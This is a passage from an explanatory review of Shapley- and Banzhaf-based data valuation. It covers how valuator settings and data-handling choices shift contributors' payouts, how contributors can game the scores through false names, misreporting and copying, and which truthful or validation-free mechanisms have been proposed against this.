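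A minimum coalition size evens out the shares because the contributor who brings the coalition up to that size gets the credit for everything the earlier arrivals contributed, and every contributor is equally likely to be the one who does so.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Accuracy counts a false positive and a missed case as equally bad. Net benefit, the measure Diehl and Wilson use, multiplies false positives by a weight that the valuator sets, then subtracts the result from true positives.

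Suppose one clinic's records raise true positives by 6 points and false positives by 4, whichever coalition they join. Another clinic's records raise true positives by 3 points and don't affect false positives. If false positives have a weight of 1, the first clinic's value is 2 points and the second's is 3, so the first gets 40% of the money. If the weight is 1.5, the first clinic gets nothing. The right weight depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and doctors and patients may well disagree about that.

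### How far payouts moved

Diehl and Wilson tested each decision separately on five datasets, favoring medical and social topics. Three were classification tasks and two were regression tasks (predicting a number). They tried minimum coalition sizes of up to a tenth of the dataset, compared squared error with its square root, and tried 100 false-positive weights between 1 and 1.5. They scaled the payouts to average one unit per person, then recorded how much each person's payout could change.

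In the credit dataset, the median person's payout differed by about five units between the least and most favourable minimum sizes, and some people's differed by as many as 15. Diehl and Wilson also drew 100 random groups from each dataset, each with a tenth of its people. They found that a valuator could favour a whole group, because members' gains and losses did not cancel out.

The five-unit figure compares each person's best setting with their worst, and no single setting is best for everyone, because the payouts always have the same total. The values are also estimates from random samples, so the gap between a person's highest and lowest values tends to exceed the true gap. Even so, a median shift of five times the average payout would be hard to defend to the people being paid.

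The effect on data cleaning was smaller. Diehl and Wilson applied a rule that drops the lowest-valued 10% of the data, and for between 2% and 5% of data points, the choice of setting determined whether they were dropped. So at least half of the points dropped under one setting would also be dropped under all the others tested for that decision.

These tests changed one decision at a time, but a valuator could combine several. Diehl and Wilson also list decisions they did not test, including whether to retune the learning algorithm for each coalition.

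### Why the search is cheap

The valuator has to train the models only once. If it stores every model's predictions on the validation set, it can try a new transformation or a new weight for false positives with simple arithmetic. A group's total value changes linearly with the weight, so the highest and lowest totals are at the two ends of the permitted range, and the valuator needs to try only those two weights.

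A semivalue is a sum of separate contributions from each coalition size, so the valuator can choose the best option for each size independently. With three ways to handle each of the ten smallest coalition sizes, the valuator needs to test only 30 options instead of all 59,049 combinations. Training models on such small coalitions usually takes little time.

Diehl and Wilson prove that, for the kinds of decision they study, the number of extra evaluations needed to find a nearly optimal setting for any chosen group grows only polynomially with the size of the dataset, while the number of scores needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially. The proofs concern a group's total value and do not cover methods with a direct formula, such as KNN-Shapley. An honest valuator can use the same shortcuts to find out how much its results depend on the settings.

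### Do other semivalues help?

When there are many contributors, the Banzhaf value gives almost no weight to very small coalitions, so in Diehl and Wilson's tests its rankings were much steadier than the Shapley rankings when the minimum coalition size changed. The Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as the Shapley rankings when the other two decisions changed.

The protection disappears when there are few contributors. If each hospital alone scores 60%, the Banzhaf values of A, B and C go from 5, 5 and 15 to 8.75, 8.75 and 16.25. C's share of the total falls from 60% to 48%, a bigger drop than under the Shapley value.

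Leave-one-out never uses small coalitions, so the rules for them don't affect it. Transforming the score doesn't change the leave-one-out ranking either, because the contributor whose removal leaves the worst model comes first on any scale. It does change the amounts. In the sales example, B's leave-one-out share is 26% with squared error and 38% with the square root. The weight on false positives can change both the amounts and the ranking.

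### Accuracy or F1?

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, studied what happens when the valuator switches between two standard performance measures, accuracy and F1. F1 rewards a model for finding more of the real positives and raising fewer false alarms.

Whether a training example helped can depend on whether the model is scored by accuracy or F1. Suppose 10 of 100 validation cases are positive, and a model finds 2 of them with no false alarms. Its accuracy is 92% and its F1 is 0.33. After training with one more example, the model predicts positive more often and finds 6 of the positive cases, with 6 false alarms. Accuracy falls to 90%, but F1 rises to 0.55.

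Tamine and colleagues used both measures to value 100 training examples from each of eight datasets, keeping the random orders and training procedure the same. The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of values. A negative number means the order was more reversed than preserved.

| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
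| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

On the credit data, nearly three-quarters of all pairs of examples swapped places in the Shapley value ranking. The validation sets had only 50 examples, and larger ones might give steadier rankings.

The Banzhaf value did better on every dataset except Pol, but its advantage depends on which measures are compared. When Tamine and colleagues compared accuracy with log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, the Banzhaf correlations ranged from −0.53 to 0.38. The Shapley correlations were above 0.5 on three datasets and below −0.5 on three others.

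They explain the Banzhaf value's steadiness geometrically. They compute two values for each training example, one for its effect on the share of validation cases that the model correctly labels positive, and one for its effect on the share that the model labels positive, correctly or not. These values are the example's coordinates on a chart. Accuracy, F1 and many similar measures are approximately weighted sums of the two, so choosing a measure means choosing a direction on the chart, and the examples are ranked by their order along that direction.

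If all the points lie on one line through the origin, changing the direction rarely changes their order. Banzhaf values come close to this. They depend mostly on mid-sized coalitions, and on the Titanic data an example's two effects were most closely aligned at those sizes. On the Breast data the effects were aligned at every size, and all the semivalues did well.

Tamine and colleagues use this to measure robustness. They take the average angle the direction must turn before a given number of pairs swap places, and divide it by 45 degrees, the highest possible average. A set of 100 examples has 4,950 pairs. On the credit data, a turn of about 4 degrees swaps 500 of them under the Shapley value, compared with about 37 degrees under the Banzhaf value. Accuracy and F1 are about 27 degrees apart on the same chart.

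This measure needs no extra training, so a valuator could easily report it alongside the values. But it averages over every direction, including those that reward mistakes. When contributors disagree about two or three particular measures, comparing the rankings those measures produce would be more informative.

Tamine and colleagues also kept accuracy as the measure and replaced logistic regression with a neural network. The average rank correlation between the two sets of Shapley values ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 across four datasets. They describe changing the model as having a weaker effect than changing the measure, but compared with switching between accuracy and F1, its effect was clearly weaker on only one of the four datasets, Titanic.

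### Preparing the data

Real records have gaps, which the valuator has to handle before training. Naggita and LaChance took nine complete datasets, deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries in one or two columns, and handled the gaps in 12 ways, from deleting incomplete rows to predicting each missing entry from the other columns. Unlike the decisions that Diehl and Wilson tested, the choice of how to handle gaps also changes the final model.

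The correlation of 0.32 reported earlier is between two rankings of people in a survey on contraceptive choice, in which 30% of the entries in two columns were missing. One ranking came from dropping the two columns and the other from filling the gaps by statistical prediction. About a third of all pairs of people changed order between the rankings. Dropping columns is more drastic than switching between two ways of filling them, so other comparisons may show smaller changes.

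The valuator's method of filling gaps in other people's records can raise or lower a contributor's value, even when that contributor's own records are complete. Naggita and LaChance tracked 15 complete data points in a software-defect dataset where only 1% of the entries in two columns were missing. The leave-one-out values of those 15 points varied widely with the method used to fill the gaps.

Leave-one-out also did worst when they compared whole rankings. On a diabetes dataset, its rankings under different methods were usually negatively correlated, while Shapley and Banzhaf rankings were usually positively correlated. So although leave-one-out resists changes to the score, it can be very sensitive to changes in the data. Naggita and LaChance warn that a data buyer who controls such choices could use them to lower the prices it pays.

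### Possible safeguards

The contributing hospitals could sign a contract that fixes every setting before anyone computes a value, including the score, the minimum coalition size, the weight on false positives and the way to fill gaps. The contract should also fix the random seed, because otherwise whoever runs the valuation could repeat the sampling and keep the estimate they preferred.

This would prevent a search after the fact, but a valuator who knows roughly what data each hospital holds can still predict who will gain from a setting. In the example, anyone who knows that C is the only hospital with older patients can work out that a higher minimum size will cost C money. The hospitals can make the same predictions, so they may disagree about the settings as much as about whose patients to include in the validation set.

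Another safeguard is to compute the values under every setting the parties consider reasonable and publish each contributor's lowest and highest values. Diehl and Wilson praise Tang and colleagues' chest X-ray study for repeating the valuation with other models and another validation set. A range is useful for data cleaning because the valuator can limit removal to examples that rank low under every setting.

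If the valuation gives a range for B's share, from 18% to 30%, the parties still have to agree on a single payment. Splitting the difference at 24% isn't neutral, because by additivity 24% is B's Shapley share under a third score that gives the two original scores equal weight. The parties also have to agree on which settings are reasonable enough to include in the range.

Naggita and LaChance propose a standard document, the DValCard, to accompany any set of data values. It has six parts: an introduction, a flowchart of the process, the data being valued, the valuation method, the results, and a statement of ethical issues and recommendations. Their sample card covers 1,600 handwritten digits. They report that removing the lowest-valued fifth of the data left a set with only 0.2% fives and 3.3% fours, although each digit originally made up about 10%. In the card, they advise against using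 the values to select data.

A contributor who read that card would learn something important that the values alone don't show. But the sample card lists only the settings the valuator used, so a reader can't tell whether the valuator tried 50 others first. Naggita and LaChance also expect it to be hard to enforce the standard and to persuade people to adopt it.

Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough if the valuator can still choose any utility function. They suggest records of how the valuator built the function, specifications set by consensus, and field-specific regulations that limit the acceptable choices.

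An outside auditor could check that the valuator followed the agreed settings by retraining a random sample of the coalitions. If the valuator had falsified 5% of 22,000 scores, an auditor who retrained 100 coalitions would find at least one false score more than 99% of the time, provided that training gives the same result when repeated. The auditor would need access to the contributors' data, which may be private. A regulator or the contributors would still have to judge whether the agreed settings were fair.

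Naggita and LaChance consider a straightforward use of leave-one-out or Shapley-based values unsuitable for setting fair pay. They suggest that in many cases it would be easier to pay people consistently by pricing data in advance, independently of any model or performance measure. With fixed prices, the valuator could not move credit by adjusting the score. But the buyer would pay the same for data that greatly improved the model as for data that did nothing for it, unless the buyer could tell them apart beforehand.

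## Can contributors game the scores?

A hospital that knows how the scores work can raise its payment without improving its records, and the easiest way may be to join twice. Suppose hospital A registers as two hospitals, A1 and A2, and either half of its records is still enough to give the model the full 10 points for younger patients. Three contributors now share those 10 points equally, so A collects 6⅔ points instead of 5, and B's value falls from 5 to 3⅓. C would gain nothing by registering twice, because it already gets all the credit for older patients.

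### Joining under several names

Splitting data across several names also raises a contributor's score when data is useful only in combination. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give the case of two contributors whose data is worth 0 separately and 1 together. Each has a Shapley value of ½. If one of them splits its data between two names so that the model needs both halves as well as the other contributor's data, each of the three names gets ⅓, and the splitter collects ⅔. In general, if n contributors are all indispensable and one of them splits its data across k names in this way, its share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). With ten contributors and three names, its share rises from 10% to 25%.

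In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call splitting data among several names a shell company attack. They prove that it raises a contributor's total value on average under ordinary conditions, where all the data comes from the same population, each extra example helps less than the one before, and the decline gradually slows. Suppose one batch of data adds 8 points of accuracy, a second adds 4 and a third adds 2. Contributor X holds two batches and Y holds one. X adds 12 points if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 9, and Y's is 5. If X registers each batch under its own name, three identical contributors share the 14 points equally, and X's total value rises to 9⅓.

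Lee and colleagues compute a Shapley value for each example and give each contributor the sum of their examples' values. If each batch above were one example, X would get 9⅓ whether it split or not. This scores everyone as if they had already split their data as far as possible. Lee and colleagues prove that it is the only method that satisfies their group versions of the four Shapley conditions and keeps a contributor's value the same however the others divide up their data.

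They tested it on the image generator Stable Diffusion, after training it further on 30 logos from each of four brands. They then split each of Google's and Sprite's sets into groups of 20 and 10. With ordinary Shapley values, the two brands' total shares of the credit rose, and both got more credit than Vodafone for images the model generated when asked for a Vodafone logo. With the summed values, the shares stayed stable.

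With this method, the number of models to score grows with the number of examples instead of the number of contributors, although Lee and colleagues found a shortcut that estimates a contributor's sum directly. The method also rewards copying, because useless duplicates add to a contributor's sum, as in the earlier example from Garrido-Lucero and colleagues. Lee and colleagues suggest deleting duplicates beforehand, and say that a general defence against both attacks is still an open problem.

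Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can both pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and stop contributors from gaining by using false names. Their proof is the example in which the splitter's share rises from ½ to ⅔. Only one rule pays every name its exact Shapley value, so the theorem shows only that this rule rewards splitting. Other rules may not reward it, and the Shapley value itself may not when the players are something other than names.

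Under the Banzhaf value, for instance, the splitter in that example gains nothing by using two names and loses by using three or more. But if the valuator rescales the Banzhaf values to pay out all the money, each of the three names again gets a third.

Burnat and Davidson propose treating clusters of data as the players in the Shapley calculation. The valuator groups submissions that appear to be the same data, using evidence such as digital fingerprints, similarity scores or records of origin. It replaces copies with a single representative, values the clusters, and divides each cluster's value among the names that submitted its data. They prove that an owner gains nothing by using false names if those names leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged and the owner's combined share of each cluster's value does not depend on how many names it uses.

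They tested the idea on synthetic data from eight contributors with 60 examples each. The table shows the attacker's total payment as a multiple of what it would receive by acting honestly.

| Attack | Ordinary Shapley value | Clusters based on similarity | Clusters based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting data among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
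| Near-copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Comparing data for similarity catches copies, but the two halves of a split dataset need not resemble each other, so the valuator has to know who owns each account. The similarity threshold is also hard to set. The defence against near-copies worked at thresholds of 0.90 and above for photographs, but at 0.90 and below for news articles, where it failed at 0.95. On the made-up data, a loose threshold of 0.85 merged the data of unrelated contributors and gave the attacker's several names a bigger part of the result. This gave an attacker who split their data 1.84 times the honest amount, which is worse than having no defence.

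If the contributors are a few hospitals, checking registration documents would be simpler than any of this. If strangers sign up online, the valuator could charge for each name. In the example with two indispensable contributors, the splitter gains a sixth of the total by adding a second name and another twelfth by adding a third. With a fee of one-tenth of the total for each extra name, adding the second would still be profitable, but adding the third would not.

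### Misreporting during retraining

In federated learning, the server never sees the data, so to compute Shapley values it has to ask contributors to retrain on many subsets of their data. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* that a contributor can use different data from what the server asked for, and that the server would struggle to notice.

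The attack works when each contributor holds several blocks of data, such as records from different regions, and the server values each block separately. A contributor's total is then a weighted sum of the coalitions' scores, and some of the weights are negative. Suppose X holds blocks x₁ and x₂, and Y holds only y. The score of the coalition {x₁, y} has a weight of −1/6 in X's total and +1/6 in Y's. Its weight in X's total is negative because a poor score for {x₁, y} makes x₂ look like a bigger improvement when it joins. If X spoils its data whenever the server asks for that coalition, and the score falls by 30 points, X gains 5 points and Y loses 5. The score of x₁ alone has a positive weight, so X would secretly train on x₂ as well when the server asks for x₁ alone. The attack doesn't harm the final model, because the contributors trained it before the valuation began.

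Zheng and colleagues tried the attack with three contributors who held 11 or 12 blocks between them. On average, the attacker raised its Shapley value by 139% in a task about apartment rents, 106% in one about bank marketing and 210% in one about diabetes. The Banzhaf value was about as vulnerable. Beta Shapley was less vulnerable, rising by 16%, 0% and 0%. The false values also led the server to choose worse data. When it picked two blocks by Shapley value in the rent task, the attack reduced accuracy from 89.9% to 83.5%.

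Truth-Shapley addresses misreporting in two stages. The server first computes a Shapley value for each contributor, using only coalitions in which everyone present trains on all their data. A contributor's value rises with every score it can influence, so it wants all of those scores to be high. The server then divides that value among the contributor's own blocks with a second Shapley calculation, so misreporting at this stage can only move credit between those blocks. The method also needs fewer models than valuing every block in one calculation. With three contributors and four blocks each, it needs 175 models instead of 4,095.

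In the tests, the attack changed Truth-Shapley values by 0%. This result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because the attack exploits weights that Truth-Shapley doesn't have. The proof assumes that each contributor believes its complete dataset scores at least as well as any other data it could use. That is reasonable for a contributor who wants a share of the model's revenue, but not for one who also wants to sabotage the model, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

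The remedies for misreporting and splitting conflict. Truth-Shapley treats each contributor as a single player, which lets contributors profit by using extra names. Lee and colleagues add up the values of single examples, an extreme form of the block-by-block valuation that rewards misreporting. A valuator who holds all the data can do the training and safely add up the values of examples, but one who relies on the contributors to train needs Truth-Shapley and a reliable check on identities.

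### Tailoring data to a known validation set

A contributor who has a single verified identity and takes no part in the retraining still chooses what data to submit. According to *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Zheng, Kwon, Qi and Zou (2024) described in *Truthful Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* how contributors who know the validation set can raise the value of their dataset by discarding data that doesn't match it.

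In the earlier census example, a contributor could raise their score by withholding useful data. A typical training example there raises accuracy on its own class by 1 point and lowers accuracy on the other by 0.8 points. If 75% of the validation cases come from one class, an example from that class is worth 0.55 points and one from the other class is worth −0.35. Assuming these effects add up, a contributor with one of each scores 0.20 for submitting both and 0.55 for submitting only the first. But if the model will be used on equal numbers of each class, withholding the second example halves how much the contributor actually improves accuracy, from 0.2 points to 0.1.

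A contributor who has the validation examples could submit them as training data. In the KNN-Shapley calculation with five training examples and K = 2, the model already classifies the validation example correctly. Adding a copy of that example leaves the score at 1, but the copy receives 0.28 of the credit. The credit for each of the two nearest original examples drops from 0.42 to 0.28.

Keeping the validation set secret stops both tricks, but a contributor can still guess what the set contains. It may also be able to raise its score by making its data look more informative than it is, as copying data does under some scores that use no validation set. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* therefore combines a secret validation set with a score that is highest, on average, for honest data.

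### How the secret set rewards honesty

The mechanism works with Bayesian models, which start from a prior (a probability for each possible setting of the model's parameters) and revise it as they see data. Their predictions are probabilities instead of simple labels. The score of a coalition C is

v(C) = log p(T | data of C) − log p(T)

where T is the secret validation set, p(T) is the probability that the model gives to T before training, and p(T | data of C) is the probability it gives to T after training on the coalition's data. A coalition scores well if its data makes the secret outcomes less surprising, and a coalition with no data scores zero.

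Suppose the secret set is a single patient. Before training, the model gives a 50% chance that the patient is ill, and a hospital's true records imply a 70% chance. The hospital doesn't know the diagnosis, so 70% is its best estimate. The table shows what the hospital should expect from each of three submissions, based on that estimate.

| Prediction after training | Score if ill | Score if healthy | Expected score |
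|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no records) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% (true records) | 0.34 | −0.51 | 0.08 |
| 90% (records that exaggerate) | 0.59 | −1.61 | −0.07 |

Exaggerating raises the score slightly if the patient is ill but lowers it much more if not. Any prediction other than 70% lowers the score the contributor can expect. The expected loss from lying is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here the predictions from the honest data and the false data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two predictions are identical.

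Honest data here means the data that best captures what the contributor knows. For example, a hospital can honestly remove obvious errors, or add rotated copies of its scans if it knows that rotation doesn't affect the diagnosis.

The 2024 paper had already proved that contributors do best by being honest when each one's reward is the score of its own data alone. But that reward doesn't account for overlap between contributors' data. In one test, a first contributor had 400 examples, a second had 300 different ones, and a third had 250 that were all among the first contributor's 400. Scored alone, the second contributor got 0.131 and the third got 0.135. The second's Shapley value was 0.049 and the third's was 0.042, so Shapley values ranked the contributor with new data higher.

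Shapley values preserve the incentive to be honest. Each marginal contribution is the difference between two scores, and a contributor's submission affects only the score that includes its data. Honesty maximises the expected value of that score for every coalition. The Shapley value gives each of these scores a positive weight, so honesty also maximises the expected Shapley value. The same argument works for any semivalue.

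The guarantee also assumes that the other contributors are honest. If B submits false records, A may do better by distorting its own to compensate. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which nobody expects to gain by lying as long as nobody else lies. With Shapley values, the contributors' total expected reward is also highest when everyone is honest, so as a group they have no reason to prefer another equilibrium. A valuator could make the guarantee depend less on other people's honesty by giving more weight to small coalitions, but the rewards would then account less for overlap between contributors' data.

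Plain accuracy doesn't have the same property, because it measures only whether the most likely label is right. In the example, predictions of 70% and 90% both mean "ill", so they are equally likely to be right, and exaggerating doesn't lower the hospital's expected score. A contributor could even plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave on certain inputs without lowering its score, provided that the model's predicted labels on the validation set stay the same. These cases show that a contributor can lie under accuracy without lowering its score, but not that lying would raise it. The researchers leave models that aren't Bayesian to future work.

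The proof also requires that contributors agree on the model and the prior, that each submit a single dataset under a verified identity, and that the secret cases follow the pattern the model assumes. Converting scores into payments is difficult too, because the scores have no upper limit and aren't in dollars. If the valuator fixes an amount per unit of score in advance, contributors still earn the most by being honest. If it divides revenue in proportion to Shapley values, the amount per unit depends on what everyone submits, and the proof no longer applies. Capping payments also weakens the incentive to be honest. In one test with a cap, a contributor who submitted three copies of its data got the same maximum reward it would have got honestly.

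### Tests of five dishonest strategies

The researchers ran experiments with three contributors, two of them honest. The other one either submitted its true data or cheated in one of five ways:

- submitting only half its data
- corrupting some of the labels or outcomes
- submitting three copies of everything
- adding invented cases with wrong labels
- adding noise to the inputs.

Each of the four tasks had its own Bayesian model. One used data from a made-up formula, and the others predicted heart disease, a power plant's output and blood cell types.

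On every task except blood cells, the contributor got its highest Shapley value, averaged over 20 validation sets, by submitting its data honestly. When it withheld half its data or corrupted the labels, the other, honest contributors' values rose because their data mattered more. On the blood-cell task, submitting copies of its data gave it a slightly higher value than honesty did. The researchers attribute this to a very uncertain prior, which meant that repeating the data made the model more confident about cases it already predicted well.

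Copying was the hardest strategy to discourage. In a version of the blood-cell task with six contributors, it raised the cheater's value by about 0.6%. On the made-up formula with 20 contributors, a contributor who copied received a value of 0.01605, compared with 0.01608 for an honest one, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. A contributor who submitted half the data received about a third less than an honest one, and one who added invented cases received a negative value.

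The mechanism failed more seriously when the validation labels were noisy. Honest submissions still earned the highest reward with a little noise, but as the noise increased, submitting half the data or corrupted data began to earn more. These submissions make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when a validation label is wrong.

A single patient can illustrate the effect. Suppose a hospital's true records imply a 95% chance of illness, and half of them imply 80%. If the validation labels are correct, the expected log-probability of the outcome is −0.20 with all the records and −0.29 with half, so the hospital scores higher by submitting everything. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the scores are −0.73 and −0.54, and the hospital does better by withholding half. That much noise is realistic, since radiologists found about as much in a random sample of Tang and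 colleagues' chest X-rays.

If the valuator knew the error rate, they could build it into the model, and contributors would again earn the most by being honest. The researchers also suggest removing validation cases that don't fit the model, though that gives the valuator another decision that affects the payments.

Honesty usually remained a contributor's best strategy when a second contributor corrupted its data. But when the corruption was heavy, the first contributor could sometimes gain by submitting copies of its own data, which outweighed the false data.

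### What secrecy costs the contributors

The researchers say one limitation of their mechanism is that it needs a trusted valuator who won't alter the validation set or collude with a contributor. They suggest that third-party platforms, contracts and verification checks could provide this trust.

Keeping the validation set secret probably also disadvantages honest contributors, although this is an inference from how the mechanism works. They can't inspect the set that determines their payment, so they can't object to it. If most of the patients in the set were younger, hospital C would receive a low payment without knowing whether the cause was the mix of patients, mistakes in the validation labels or a problem with its own records. An outside auditor could examine the set for the contributors, but they would then have to trust the auditor.

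For models that predict an outcome from a patient's record, the proof treats the validation records as known and only the outcomes as uncertain. In theory, the valuator could therefore compromise by showing everyone the validation patients' records, or at least their ages, and hiding only the diagnoses. C could complain about the mix before submitting anything, and nobody would expect to gain by lying. But hospitals would have less incentive to submit all their data, since one that saw no older patients in the set would lose nothing by leaving out its own. Publishing records would also raise the privacy problem again, and a hospital that recognised a patient could look up the diagnosis.

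Alternatively, the valuator could publish a digital fingerprint of the secret set before anyone submits data, then reveal the set after making the payments. Contributors could check that the set hadn't changed and dispute its labels or mix of cases. But the valuator couldn't use the same set again, so each round would need new cases with expert labels. Even an unrevealed set would become less secret with reuse. For example, a hospital that added older patients one year and saw its payment rise would have learned something about the mix of cases.

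## Can data be valued without an agreed validation set?

Yes, several published methods do this, but each needs a substitute for the validation set. Some score the training data directly, by how much a model could learn from it or by how varied it is. Others use the contributors' own records as test cases. Most of these methods can still use the Shapley formula, which works with any rule that assigns a number to every coalition of contributors.

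### Information gain

Sim and colleagues, who described the two hospitals that could not agree on whose diabetes patients to test, value data by information gain. Like the secret-set mechanism in the previous section, this needs a Bayesian model. A coalition's score is

v(C) = H(θ) − H(θ | data of C)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and H for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Data is valuable if it leaves the model much less uncertain than before.

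Suppose a model has to learn a single number, such as the average blood sugar of a group of patients, and its initial uncertainty about that number is as large as the variation between patients. After n records, the information gain is ½ ln(n + 1). One record gives a gain of 0.35, a hundred give 2.31 and two hundred give 2.65. The second hundred add little because the first hundred already give a fairly good estimate of the average. Sim and colleagues prove more generally that extra data never lowers the information gain, and that a contributor's data adds less to a coalition that already has more data, provided that the datasets are independent once the parameters are known.

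Information gain assumes nothing about which patients the model will meet, but the model's design still gives some patients more weight than others. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 100 younger patients, C has 100 older ones, and the model learns one number for each age group. The Shapley values are 1.33 for A, 1.33 for B and 2.31 for C, which gives C 47% of the total. If the model instead learns separate numbers for older men and older women, and C has 50 records of each, C's value rises to 3.93 and its share to 60%. The hospitals therefore have a reason to disagree about which parameters the model should have, even though they no longer have to agree on which patients it will meet.

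In this example the gain depends only on the number of records, not on the blood sugar readings. In Bayesian linear regression with a known noise level, the outcomes don't affect the gain either, so a hospital that filled in its outcomes at random would get full credit. In other Bayesian models the outcomes can affect the gain, but a model can also become certain of something false.

Copying also pays. The model treats ten copies of one record as ten patients, which raises the record's value from 0.35 to 1.20.

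### Volume and robust volume

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, do without the Bayesian model and measure how varied the data is. They put the data in a matrix X, with a row for each record and a column for each feature, and define its volume as

Vol(X) = √det(XᵀX)

With two features, each record can be drawn as an arrow on a flat chart. Each pair of arrows forms a parallelogram, and the squared volume is the sum of the squared areas of these parallelograms. The records (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a volume of 1. If the second record is instead (1, 0.1), which is almost the same as the first, the volume is 0.1.

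Valuators usually standardise the features first, so each record's vector starts from the average record, and unusual records have longer vectors. In one test by Xu and colleagues, three providers held data from the bottom, middle and top thirds of every feature's range, respectively. Every method compared, including some that used a validation set, gave the middle provider the least credit.

They also prove that, for linear regression with one feature, whichever of two datasets has the larger volume always gives the smaller error on the two datasets combined. This is because the best line for the combined data is an average of the two separate lines, weighted by squared volume, so it is closer to the line from the larger-volume dataset.

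The same argument shows a weakness, because the combined data includes the larger contributor's outcomes. If those outcomes are wrong, they pull the combined line towards the wrong answer, and the larger dataset still has the smaller error.

With more than one feature there is no such guarantee. Xu and colleagues drew 500 random pairs of equally sized datasets. With up to ten features, the dataset with more volume predicted better more than half the time, though random guessing would be right half the time. They also show that for some pairs, either dataset can predict better, depending on the outcomes. Results were more encouraging in simulations with eight providers of data on credit card transactions and carpool fares. Adding the datasets with the most volume first reduced the error on the training data faster than adding them at random. Results on new data showed the same pattern but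 were noisier.

Plain volume has no protection against copying. If a contributor submits everything twice, every entry in XᵀX doubles. With two features the volume doubles, and with ten features it grows 32-fold. Robust volume limits this in three steps:

1. Divide the feature space into small cubes. In the tests, each was usually a tenth of a standard deviation wide.
2. Replace the records in each cube with their average, and compute the volume of the averages.
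3. For each occupied cube, multiply the result by 1 + α + α² + … + α^m, where m is the number of records in the cube and α is a number below 1.

With α = 0.1, a cube's factor is 1.1 for one record, 1.11 for two, and always less than 1.112. Small increases add up over many cubes, so Xu and colleagues recommend making α smaller as the number of distinct records grows. At their suggested setting, copying can raise a contributor's volume by only about 10%. The valuator can't tell which records are copies, so it estimates the number of distinct records by counting occupied cubes.

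They tested this on hotel reviews with three providers whose data was similar, replicating one provider's reviews twice and another's ten times. The credit for the provider with the most copies rose noticeably under information gain and plain volume, but stayed about the same under robust volume and under Shapley values computed on a validation set.

The width of the cubes is hard to choose. Wide cubes merge patients who differ, while narrow ones allow slightly altered copies to count as new patients. Shifting one feature by the width of a cube is enough to put a copy in a new cube. Xu and colleagues found that robust volume held up when the changes were small compared with the cubes, and they left the choice of width to future work.

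The evidence for the claim that robust volume is consistent with validation-based values is mixed. On Californian house prices, its correlation with the validation-based Shapley values was 0.77 in one arrangement of the data and −0.78 in another. Each test had only three providers, so the correlation can vary widely by chance.

The most serious problem is that volume ignores labels. Jahagirdar and colleagues report that it did not detect mislabelled data well. Xu and colleagues had argued in 2021 that ignoring labels can help when the labels are noisy or when the validation patients differ from future patients. That may be true for a buyer choosing among honest sellers, but in a payment scheme, a hospital could replace every diagnosis with a random one and be paid the same amount.

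### Comparing each dataset with the pool

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, consider a buyer who sees a sample from each of several vendors and wants to know whose data is best. They assume that each vendor's data is a mixture, with a share 1 − ε from the true population and a share ε from some other source. They assign a higher value to a vendor's data the closer its sample is to a reference sample.

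They measure closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The valuator chooses a function that says how similar any two records are, and then computes

MMD² = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If the samples are identical, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero. If two vendors' bad data comes from the same source, a vendor with 20% bad data is twice as far from the true population as one with 10%.

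Nobody has a sample of the true population, so the reference combines equal numbers of records from every vendor. Xu, Wang and colleagues justify the equal weights with a game in which an opponent can shuffle which vendor is which. If the valuator knows nothing about the vendors, no other weighting does better in the worst case. They also prove that using this reference instead of the true population changes a vendor's value by at most the distance between the two.

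That error can still be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose three vendors get 0%, 10% and 20% of their data from the same faulty source, so 10% of the pool comes from it. The second vendor matches the pool and gets the highest value, while the clean vendor ties for last with the worst one. If the two faulty vendors had unrelated errors, the clean vendor would come first, because unrelated errors partly cancel in the pool. To allow for this, under the proof a buyer can declare one vendor better only if the gap between their values is more than twice the pool's possible error, plus an allowance for small samples.

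The method also gives rare data low values. If hospitals A, B and C are the vendors, two-thirds of the pooled data comes from younger patients. C is then twice as far from the pool as A or B and gets the lowest value, although it is the only source of data on older patients. The method scores each vendor separately, so it doesn't reduce A's and B's values for duplicating each other. Separate scores suit a buyer choosing one vendor, but not a group dividing its earnings.

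Xu, Wang and colleagues compared each vendor's value with how well models trained on that vendor's data performed on clean test cases. The table shows the correlations for MMD against a clean validation set, MMD against the pool, and information gain, which they tried only on tasks that involved predicting a number.

| Task | MMD, clean validation set | MMD, pool | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
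| Recognising images | 0.76 | 0.56 | |
| Detecting network attacks | 0.58 | 0.46 | |
| House prices | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.91 |
| Incomes | 0.84 | 0.77 | −0.93 |

Replacing the validation set with the pool weakened the correlation on every task but never eliminated it. This is a good result because the vendors in each test shared one source of bad data, which is the harder of the two cases above. The tests fit the paper's assumption about how data goes wrong, but the method also worked in two settings that did not.

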